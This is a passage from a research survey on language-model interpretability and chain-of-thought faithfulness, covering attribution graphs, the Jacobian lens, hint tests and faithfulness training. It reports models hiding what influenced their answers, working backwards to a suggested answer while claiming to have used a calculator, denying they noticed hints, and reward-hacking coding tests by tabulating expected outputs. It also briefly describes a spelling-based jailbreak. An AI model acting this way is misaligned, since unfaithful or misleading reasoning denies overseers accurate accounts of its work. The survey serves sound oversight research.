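The model therefore used Texas as an intermediate step without needing it written down. But the graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined the two-step inference with a shortcut.

In a medical example, the model also relied on a concept that the prompt did not mention. A woman 30 weeks pregnant had severe abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and the model had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The graph shows features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed these features, the most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile system, the other diagnosis active in the graph. In cases less clear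 than this textbook one, the graphs show many heuristics operating in parallel, and some look clinically sounder than others.

### Adding 36 and 59

To study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, Lindsey and colleagues recorded each feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When the responses are plotted on a grid of these sums, a feature for "the second number ends in 9" appears as evenly spaced stripes, and a feature for an approximate total appears as a diagonal band.

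For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

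The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When they traced how the model had produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as for the bare sum, so asking in words had not made it switch to carrying.

The explanation justifies 95, since anyone can check it, but it does not expose how the model got there. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but developed its way of adding because it helped produce right answers. If so, the model's explanation need not match its method.

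Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in texts that contain no plus sign, so it isn't a special case like GPT-3's apparently separate handling of pencils and chickens. In a table of astronomical observations, one measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped predict the year 1995, because volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model therefore uses one feature for many purposes, although the researchers don't know how it determines that a citation calls for addition.

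### A step worked out backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also used attribution graphs to check written chains of thought more directly than tests based on prompts alone can. In one problem, the model had to multiply cos(23423) by 5, although it cannot calculate such a cosine directly. The model was also told that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its chain of thought, it gave the cosine as 0.8 and continued from there.

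According to the graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought changed to end at the new one. Without a suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph for that version showed no sign of a calculation, though the researchers note that they may have missed one.

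The model treated an easier problem differently. The graph and the model's text both show it taking the square root of 64 to find the square root of 0.64, and a wrong suggestion did not change its final answer. So the same model's chain of thought can reflect its computation on one problem but not on another. Both problems were artificial, though, and the researchers had a good idea of what they would find. The graph also doesn't show why the model used the suggestion on the harder problem.

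### One algorithm or many heuristics

Estimating a sum and looking up its last digit is not how we would program a computer to add. Small networks can learn a cleaner method. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer that had learned to add as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 112 + 3 makes 2. The network turns each number into an angle and represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines two angles x and y by a rule from school trigonometry,

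cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and favours the answer whose angle matches the total. It does this for several sizes of angle at once, so that the right answer stands out from its neighbours. The same procedure covers all 12,769 possible sums.

Gradient descent arrived at this method without anyone specifying it, so training does not always produce tangled solutions. But the network learned the method late, after first memorising its training examples, and it took much more training before it could solve sums it had not seen.

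The mechanisms found in language models look messier. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how several models do arithmetic. They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result in a certain range, and slightly raise the probability of answers that fit the pattern. They found no single algorithm, and called the combination a "bag of heuristics".

The networks in the two studies differ in what they had to learn as well as in size. Nanda's network was trained on only one kind of sum, whereas a language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else in its training text and may gain little from a perfect method. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to fall in between. Its two paths are heuristics, but each covers many sums, and at least one of their features is also useful outside arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues also found that it shares more features across languages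 than a smaller, less capable model does. This suggests that more capable models rely on more general features, but the comparison covers only two models and doesn't show whether arithmetic methods become cleaner with scale.

A cleaner algorithm can be harder to understand. Few people would recognise addition in a set of cosines, but most people can follow the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

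### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Every graph includes corrections for the imitation's errors, which nobody can interpret. The graphs also don't explain why information moves between positions, so they can show that the model used the suggested answer 4 but not why it attended to that answer.

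Graphs of a model's response also don't explain why some features stay inactive. In one test, a prompt got the model to spell out "bomb" from the letters of other words and begin giving instructions before it refused. The graph shows what produced the words, but not why the features for refusing stayed almost inactive. The researchers suspected that the model had recognised the word without connecting it to the request for instructions. When they artificially activated a feature for bomb-making, the model could refuse at once, which supports their guess.

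Even a graph that predicts the right output may describe the wrong mechanism. In the two-layer network of the previous section, inserting R and its inverse changed everything between the layers without changing the output. The imitation could similarly reach "Austin" through steps that the original never takes, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that some indirect connections in their graphs may not exist in the original model. Tests on the original reduce this risk without removing it, because several mechanisms can contribute to the same answer. Almost every prompt that Lindsey and colleagues studied involved more than one. When the model says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, for example, one path depends on his name, and another promotes sports in general as answers because the question contains the word "sport".

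Labelling features and grouping them by hand also takes a lot of work, and each graph explains only one output token, while a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. For these models, researchers often look for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a whole type of behaviour. Hu and colleagues report studies that found directions for reflection and for backtracking, which means abandoning one approach and returning to an earlier point. Researchers can make a model do more or less of either by adding the direction to its activations or subtracting it. However, steering too strongly can bring the original behaviour back, and in one study steering worked best after the model had finished setting out the problem. The direction for backtracking seems to exist already in models without reasoning training, so this training may mainly teach a model when to use it.

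Other studies in the survey only decoded activations, and found that those in certain layers contain information about whether the model's answer is correct. As with the orbit networks, this does not show that the model uses the information, so it is weaker evidence than a successful intervention.

### Words a model is ready to produce

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduce the Jacobian lens, a newer method that requires less computation and gives a broader view. They apply it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later and larger Anthropic model. The lens finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

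To build the lens, the researchers measure how a tiny change in a middle layer affects the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. If raising one number by 0.01 raises another by 0.02, the effect is 2. The Jacobian is the table of all these effects. They average it over many positions in a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h′/∂h,

where h is the list of activations at the middle layer and h′ the list at the final layer. Multiplying any activation by J, then applying the model's usual final step, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers read off the tokens with the highest scores. Averaging is important because the effects in any single text depend on what the model happens to be doing there, whereas the average shows what an activation tends to make the model say.

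Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

The lens can pick out a step that the model never writes. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer became 6. They repeated the test on 50 questions that each needed one unstated step. The answer changed to fit the new step in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

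Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect earlier in the network than swapping "8" for "6", by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This suggests that the "spider" swap does not change the answer directly. If it did, because the direction for "spider" already contained a little of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also tested whether other ways of representing the concept would have worked as well. They derived a direction for each unstated concept without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part made up 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

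Not everything the model does depends on this space. In one experiment, researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, they removed the ten most active word directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to produce. In the strongest version, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to almost zero.

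Some of the evidence comes from decoding alone. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about something while it copied out a sentence, words such as "fail" and "damn" appeared among the top readouts in more than 80 per cent of trials. In the version without its training as an assistant, they appeared in at most 30 per cent. The words could be a reaction to having failed, but Gurnee and colleagues have not shown that failure caused them to appear, and the instruction itself might have done so.

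The lens has other limits. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly meaningless, and some later ones also make no sense to the researchers. A readout is also only a list, so it could contain "Ann", "Bill" and "introduced" without showing who introduced whom, the distinction that Fodor and Pylyshyn's symbols were meant to preserve. The model may represent this distinction in some other way that the lens does not show.

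The title refers to a theory of human consciousness which holds that information becomes conscious when many processes in the brain can use it. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that the figure of about 25 active concepts is probably too high, because several words may describe a single idea. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, reports that the core claims held up in a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. The replication matters because most of the original evidence concerns one company's models. Nanda expects the lens to be limited but useful, for instance for generating hypotheses when a model behaves strangely.

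### Descriptions in sentences

Other methods turn activations into sentences, which can express relations that a list of words cannot. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in text and then reconstructs the activation from that text alone. Both methods only decode activations, so researchers would still have to change the model itself to show that it uses what they describe.

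These descriptions are harder to check than a swap. Researchers can test an oracle on questions with known answers, but it can also answer well by guessing. If an activation comes from a prompt about spiders, "it is working out the number of legs" is a reasonable guess whatever the model was doing. The oracle should therefore do better than a language model that has seen the prompt but not the activation, which is the kind of comparison Nisbett and Wilson demanded for people. An autoencoder's accurate reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that every statement in it is true. Gurnee and colleagues note that such methods take substantially more compute than the lens and carry an additional risk of confabulation. The lens needs one table per layer, which researchers calculate once and can then apply to any activation.

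### Comparing the readout with the written reasoning

Researchers have since used the Jacobian lens to look for unfaithful chains of thought. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of chains written for the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful. They calculated how the activations differed at each layer and along the length of the chain, then used the lens to translate the differences into words. Using the same question for both chains kept the topic from dominating the result.

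The words associated with faithful chains referred to the content of the problem throughout, and words for checking became more common towards the end. In unfaithful chains, references to the problem faded early, and words for explaining and reporting dominated. For a new chain, the researchers measured how strongly its activations matched the words associated with faithfulness, where in the network they matched, and how the match changed along the chain. A simple classifier used these measurements to label the chain faithful or unfaithful.

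Tests on five datasets measured the classifier's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on faithful chains and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier averaged 0.749 for the model Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1, more than nine percentage points above the best competing method for each. For Qwen3, a language model that judged the chains from their text averaged about 0.58. The activations therefore contain evidence about faithfulness that is missing from the text or hard to find there.

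Even so, the classifier gets about one chain in four wrong, and its performance varies widely. For Qwen3, a version without the measurements for individual words scored 0.831 on one dataset but 0.603 on a set of biology questions. The classifier reads the activations without changing them, so it can find patterns that accompany unfaithful chains but cannot show that those patterns cause the unfaithfulness. Its accuracy is also measured against the benchmarks' labels, and assigning those labels requires deciding whether each chain reflects the computation behind it.

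## Does the chain of thought reflect the computation?

The labels behind Wang and colleagues' results depend on a test of faithfulness, which is how far a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. A chain can be good in other ways and still be unfaithful.

Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, but its chain of thought discusses only her debts. The chain may be plausible (it convinces a reader) and legible (a reader can follow it easily), but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the postcode. A chain that switches between Chinese and English and breaks off in the middle of sums could be faithful but barely legible.

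Monitorability is how well an observer can infer a particular property of the model's behaviour from the chain. A chain can be monitorable without being faithful. For example, if the model writes unusually long passages about debt whenever the postcode determines its decision, an observer who knows this pattern can detect the postcode's influence in chains that never mention it.

Readers can judge legibility and plausibility from the text alone. Researchers mostly judge faithfulness by changing the chain of thought or the question and seeing what happens to the answer.

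### Two routes to an answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) starts from a causal model in which the prompt P leads to the chain of thought C, which leads to the answer A. But the prompt is still part of the model's input when it writes the answer, so P can also affect A directly. On this view, a chain is unfaithful if information that decides the answer reaches A without passing through C.

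A faithful chain must then meet three requirements. It must be sufficient, so that someone who saw only the chain could predict the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. On a question with four options, a chain so vague that all four remain equally likely leaves an entropy of 2 bits, while a chain that ends "so it must be B" leaves almost none. The chain must also be complete:

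I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.

Once the chain is known, the prompt must give almost no further information about the answer. The chain must also be necessary, which means that changing it changes the answer.

A pupil who knew 7 × 8 by heart and then wrote out the sum of seven eights gave a chain of reasoning that was sufficient, because anyone could get 56 from it, but not necessary, because a slip in the addition would not have changed her answer. To test whether a model's chain is necessary, researchers have to alter it and see whether the answer changes.

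### Tampering with the chain

Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this with Claude models in 2023. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, describes four of their tests. The first compares the answer a model gives without any reasoning with the answer it gives after a full chain. The second inserts a mistake into the chain. For example, if a model has written that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, a researcher can change the 340 to 350 and see whether the answer changes from 408 to 418. The third rewords the chain while keeping its meaning, which shouldn't change the answer. The fourth replaces the chain with meaningless filler, which should change the answer if the model relies on the chain.

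*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues found the chain of thought's influence on the answer varied substantially across tasks, so no single figure describes how faithful a model is.

Mehta ran the early-answer test on newer models, using 100 primary-school word problems. When asked for only the number, GPT-5.2 gave a different answer from its full chain in 54 per cent of cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 44 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 in 27 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in 26 per cent. Mehta counts these cases as faithful and the rest as unfaithful. But a model that could have answered at once may still have used the steps it wrote, just as someone who can do a sum in her head may do it on paper. The measurements also look unstable, since the score for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.27 to 0.89 when Mehta sampled five chains per problem instead of one, although the model wrote each chain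 under the same conditions.

Inserting mistakes can also give misleading results. A model may silently correct the wrong 350 or recover the right number from the question. The answer will then stay at 408 even if the model normally relies on that line. The edit also gives the model text it would not have written.

### What a hint can show

Researchers can also edit the question instead of the chain of thought. They add a hint, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and check whether the model's answer changes to B and whether its chain of thought mentions the professor.

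Suppose a model answers a question 100 times without the hint and chooses B 30 times. With the hint, it chooses B 60 times out of 100. At most 30 of those 60 answers would have been B anyway, so at least half of them are due to the hint. But nobody can tell which ones, because a B answer looks the same whether or not it depended on the hint.

Even so, this can be enough to show that chains leave something out. If only 6 of the 60 chains mention the hint, then at least 24 of the B answers were due to the hint and came with a chain that omitted it. If 45 mention it, we can't draw that conclusion, because the 15 chains that don't mention it might all belong to answers that would have been B anyway.

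Mentioning the professor does not prove that the chain of thought is faithful either. A model can work out answer B independently and then write that the professor agrees. It can also write that it is setting his opinion aside and follow it anyway. A test that counts mentions would score both chains as faithful.

In many studies, researchers simplify the procedure by running each question once with the hint and once without. If the answer switches to the hinted option, they attribute the switch to the hint. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but adding almost any text to a question can change a model's answer, and some of those changes will be to the hinted option by chance.

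### How often models mention the hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young, they biased prompts towards one answer with features such as an authority's opinion or a pattern in the positions of the right answers to worked examples. These features systematically shifted the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

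In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models. They used six kinds of hint with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. They also found that when reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints for reward, its chains mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

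Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions from the same two sets and six similar hints, including a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen this answer before, and a supposedly stolen answer key. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases. Young then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the chain in each case acknowledged depending on the hint. By this measure, 69.7 per cent of the chains were faithful. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference between models.

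DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated since the earlier study, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. If so, both figures depend on how and when the model was tested.

The choice of classifier also had a large effect on measured faithfulness. Young's alternative method first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and used a panel of judges only if it found none. Of the chains influenced by the professor's opinion, this method classified 97.3 per cent as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 classified 53.9 per cent as faithful. Most of the difference probably comes from chains that mention the professor without presenting his opinion as a reason for the answer. It is therefore unclear whether models disclose this influence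 almost always or only about half the time.

The score also depends on which part of the output one reads. Reasoning models usually write their chain in a separate block before the reply that users see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer. The words appeared in both texts in 32.4 per cent of cases, only in the chain in 55.4 per cent, only in the reply in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93 per cent of its chains but in none of its 819 replies. The keyword search is crude, since it counts common words such as "source" and "pattern" and misses paraphrases, but a gap this large suggests that someone who reads only the replies will miss most of the chains' references to the hint.

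### Noticing, mentioning and being influenced

For *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models in December 2025. Asked to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7 per cent of 1,908 trials, but this figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked what GDP stands for, and a tag marked the wrong answer as verified. The model answered correctly and did not mention the tag. If the tag had no effect on the answer, omitting it was not unfaithful. The 20.7 per cent therefore cannot be compared with Chen and colleagues' 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which covers only trials in which the hint changed the answer.

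After each answer, Mehta asked whether the model had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. The models said they had noticed one in 99.4 per cent of trials, and Mehta concludes that they chose not to mention it. This conclusion goes too far because the question was leading and the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could find it there whether or not it had used it to answer. The figure also conflicts with the detailed results, which list 317 trials in which a model followed the hint without mentioning it and then denied having noticed one, whereas the reported rates allow for only about 33 denials.

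Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference to how often they reported hints. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100 per cent in the main experiment and to between 85 and 90 per cent in a later one with more kinds of hint. But under the same instruction, models also reported hints in 68.2 per cent of trials that contained none. In another experiment, the instruction reduced accuracy from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent and increased the share of hints they followed from 29.5 to 53.2 per cent. Mehta detected acknowledgements by searching for words as common as "notice" and "observe", without checking the results by hand, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the trials without hints show that an instruction to report hints can lead a model to report some that don't exist.

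Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on whether the hint is helpful. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. The model may discuss a harmful hint because it conflicts with the model's own working, and leave out a helpful one because it fits. If so, tests that use only harmful hints will overestimate how often models disclose what helped them.

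All these hints are artificial, and few users add a fake answer key to their questions. Young reports that Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found in 2025 that chains written without inserted hints were also frequently unfaithful. The problem therefore also occurs outside prompts designed to provoke it, although the rates from hint tests are weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere.

### When an unmentioned hint works through the text

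A chain of thought that omits a hint may still have produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete chains as unfaithful. A short text cannot report everything in billions of multiplications, so a faithful chain may have to leave out some factors that affected the answer.

They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. At least 80 per cent of the chains that ended in the hinted answer did not mention the hint. They then replaced each of these chains with three dots. The answer changed more than 20 per cent of the time in many settings, and 60 per cent of the time in one. When the answer changed, the model had needed the chain to reach the hinted answer.

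Next they measured how much of the hint's influence took each route. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given question x and chain c, and let x′ and c′ be the question with the hint and the chain the model wrote after seeing it. Then

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c),
indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c).

Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original chain raises this to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Removing the hint but inserting the chain the model wrote with the hint present gives 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.35. In this example, the hint affects the answer more through the written steps than directly, even though the steps never mention it.

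With the professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. Most of the effect was direct when a tag gave the answer, but most of it was indirect when the hint was a pattern of black squares next to the right answers in worked examples. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, however, the chains of thought made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was the tag.

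These results show that a chain that omits a hint can still affect the answer, but they don't rule out a different kind of unfaithfulness. In the loan example, the postcode might have led the model to write about the applicant's debts and not her steady income, and the paragraph about debts might then have led to the rejection. Such a chain could meet all three of Jia and colleagues' requirements, because the answer follows from it, depends on it, and needs nothing further from the prompt. It would correctly show the last part of the process but leave out why the model argued against her. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer to find a cosine value that would lead to it.

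Zaman and Srivastava's other argument for incompleteness is weaker. They sampled many chains for each question and calculated the probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma's probability reached nearly 0.9 with 16 chains. They take this as a sign that a single chain often lacks room for the hint. But the chance of at least one mention can only rise with k. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13 per cent of its chains would reach 0.89 with 16. They reply that random mentions would have produced similar growth for every hint, while the curves for the tag and the black squares stayed nearly flat. But those curves would also stay flat if the model very rarely mentioned those hints. A user also normally reads only one chain.

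These counts also depend on a language model that judged whether each chain mentioned the hint, and it judged poorly. By the researchers' own labels, only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31 per cent of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava therefore used only chains with no hint words when they repeated the tests that alter the chain or the weights, and their conclusions from those tests held.

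Counting mentions is also a weak standard for validating other measures. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 per cent, so they treated Qwen3-8B as more faithful. Their measures of sufficiency gave the same ranking, as did measures of how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the prompt and the chain. But when they blocked the answer's access to the chain, Qwen3-8B's answers changed less than the other model's. They concluded that this measure of necessity is unreliable, but Qwen3-8B may really have depended less on its chains.

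### Which steps matter

So far, the tests have treated a chain as a unit, but a reasoning model's chain can run to hundreds of steps. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step separately. They used a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here s is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model reaches a particular answer if it continues from s, and Q(s, a) is that probability after it adds step a. The researchers estimated both by having the model continue 50 times from each point and counting how often it reached the answer. This method requires no hints or changes to the text.

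In one chain of thought for a competition geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two self-checks look much alike, but the first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its correct final answer. The second uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 0.52 to about 0.94.

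Such steps are rare. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they can be confident that it changes the probability by more than 0.1. When Qwen3-1.7B worked on mathematics problems without its reasoning mode, fewer than 2 per cent of steps met this standard. In correct solutions, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks were the most likely to be consequential. In incorrect solutions, the consequential step was most often the statement of the final answer, which suggests that the model often produced its wrong answer at the end without building towards it.

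Du and colleagues tested whether a reader could pick out the consequential steps by asking several language models to rate every step. They then scored how well the ratings ranked the consequential steps highest. Random ratings would score about 0.02. Because the labels for which steps are consequential are themselves estimates, even a perfect judge could not score 1, and the researchers put the realistic maximum at roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of that maximum on the main test set. Judges trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on incorrect solutions, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on correct ones.

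This result is less surprising because the advantage compares a step with what the model might have written instead, while a reader sees only the step it did write. A brilliant remark has no advantage if the model was almost certain to make it, or to reach the same answer some other way. For the same reason, a necessary step can have an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. Each intermediate value may be indispensable, but none changes the probability of success.

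The advantage therefore measures where the outcome was still open, not which steps the computation used. The finding is still a reason to be wary of judging a chain by its dramatic moments. The chains came from small models, with at most 8 billion weights, and it is unknown whether the judges would do better on chains from larger models.

Du and colleagues also applied the method to a hint test. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 personal stories in which readers strongly agreed that the author had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58 per cent of the model's chains contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95 per cent of the time, and only 15 per cent of chains contained such a step. In most of the chains without one, the verdict was already nearly certain before the model had written anything. Even when a chain mentions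 the hint, this early certainty shows that the deliberation that follows changed little.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

A chain can also mislead readers about when the model reached its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. It calls a chain performative if the model is already confident of its final answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out.

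The researchers used three methods to predict the final answer from an unfinished chain. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, predicted it from the activations so far. In forced answering, the researchers cut the chain off and made the model choose an option immediately. In the third method, another language model read the unfinished text and reported which answer, if any, the text had reached. If the probe and the forced answer match the final answer long before the other model can identify it from the text, the chain is not revealing an answer the model could already give.

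On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the chain, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. On the harder GPQA questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates at which the probe and the reader improved along the chain differed by an average of 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so a good part of its reasoning on hard questions was also performative by this measure. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the answer to MMLU questions became predictable later, presumably because those models could recall less.

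Forced answering, which cuts the chain off, can also distinguish a model that already has the right answer from one that can reliably work it out if allowed to continue. The advantage can't distinguish them, because the chance of eventually reaching the right answer may be high in both cases.

"Performative" may overstate the evidence. A person who is fairly sure of an answer may still check it, and a written solution normally states its conclusion at the end. The researchers also told the reader to withhold judgement until the text indicated an answer, so some delay was inevitable. A probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer, but it doesn't show that the model has stopped using what it writes. Forced answering is better evidence because the model itself gives the answer.

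Some signs of hesitation seem to be informative about the chain as a whole, but not reliably about the sentence in which they appear. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in chains where the probe's prediction also shifted a good deal, and were less common in chains where the model was confident throughout. But the evidence was inconsistent on whether a given "wait" coincided with a shift, which fits the two self-checks in the geometry problem.

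The researchers also used the probe to stop the model once it was confident enough. This cut the number of tokens by up to 80 per cent on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA, with similar accuracy. Most of the text on the easier questions was therefore not needed to get the answer right, although a user might still want it as a justification.

### Training for faithfulness

Ordinary training does little to make a model disclose what influenced it. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on correct answers improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. Researchers have since tried to train for faithfulness more directly, either by specifying what a chain of thought must contain or by changing how the model learns from it.

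In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen3 models to respond in sections that restate the problem, list all the facts they would use, make a plan, reason, answer, and assess their own solution. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly, including every section in order, referring back to earlier sections, and giving a well-calibrated estimate of confidence. They gave a comparison model the same amount of training, but with ordinary chains of thought and a reward for correctness alone.

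To test disclosure, they told the models that an authoritative professor had given a certain answer, which was correct. They then looked at problems that a model got wrong without this hint and right with it. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the 8-billion-weight model mentioned the hint in 95.7 per cent of these cases, compared with 66.0 per cent for the comparison model. The difference was much smaller on GPQA, at 85.6 against 81.7 per cent.

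Sun and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the list of facts, which encourages the model to write down everything in the prompt, including hints. This makes the chain more useful, since the reader at least learns that there was a hint. But a model that lists every premise will mention the hint even when it doesn't rely on it. The trained models did mention the hint more often across all problems, not only those where it had changed the answer. The reward for referring back is similarly superficial, since the program only checks whether the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" appear in the reasoning.

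Jia and colleagues kept the reward the same but changed how it affects the weights. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a rewarded answer strengthens whatever led to it, including the direct route from the prompt to the answer. One of their methods stops the answer tokens from drawing on the prompt while the training program calculates the update. Another, CoT Gradient, lets only the token positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the update. The model still writes its chains and answers in the usual way.

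They first trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to follow the guess but seldom mentioned it. All four of the methods they tried substantially increased mentions. This measure can overcount, because it includes any chain that contains the guessed number, even if the model reached that number by working through the problem. In a better test, they changed the number in either the prompt or the chain and compared how much each change affected the answer. Under ordinary training, the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With three of the new methods, the chain mattered at least about as much as the prompt.

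In another experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and received a reward for passing visible tests. They could cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. With every method, cheating increased, and the programs passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32 per cent of the hidden ones. The chain of thought almost never revealed the table after ordinary training, but it did so much more often with CoT Gradient and two of the other methods.

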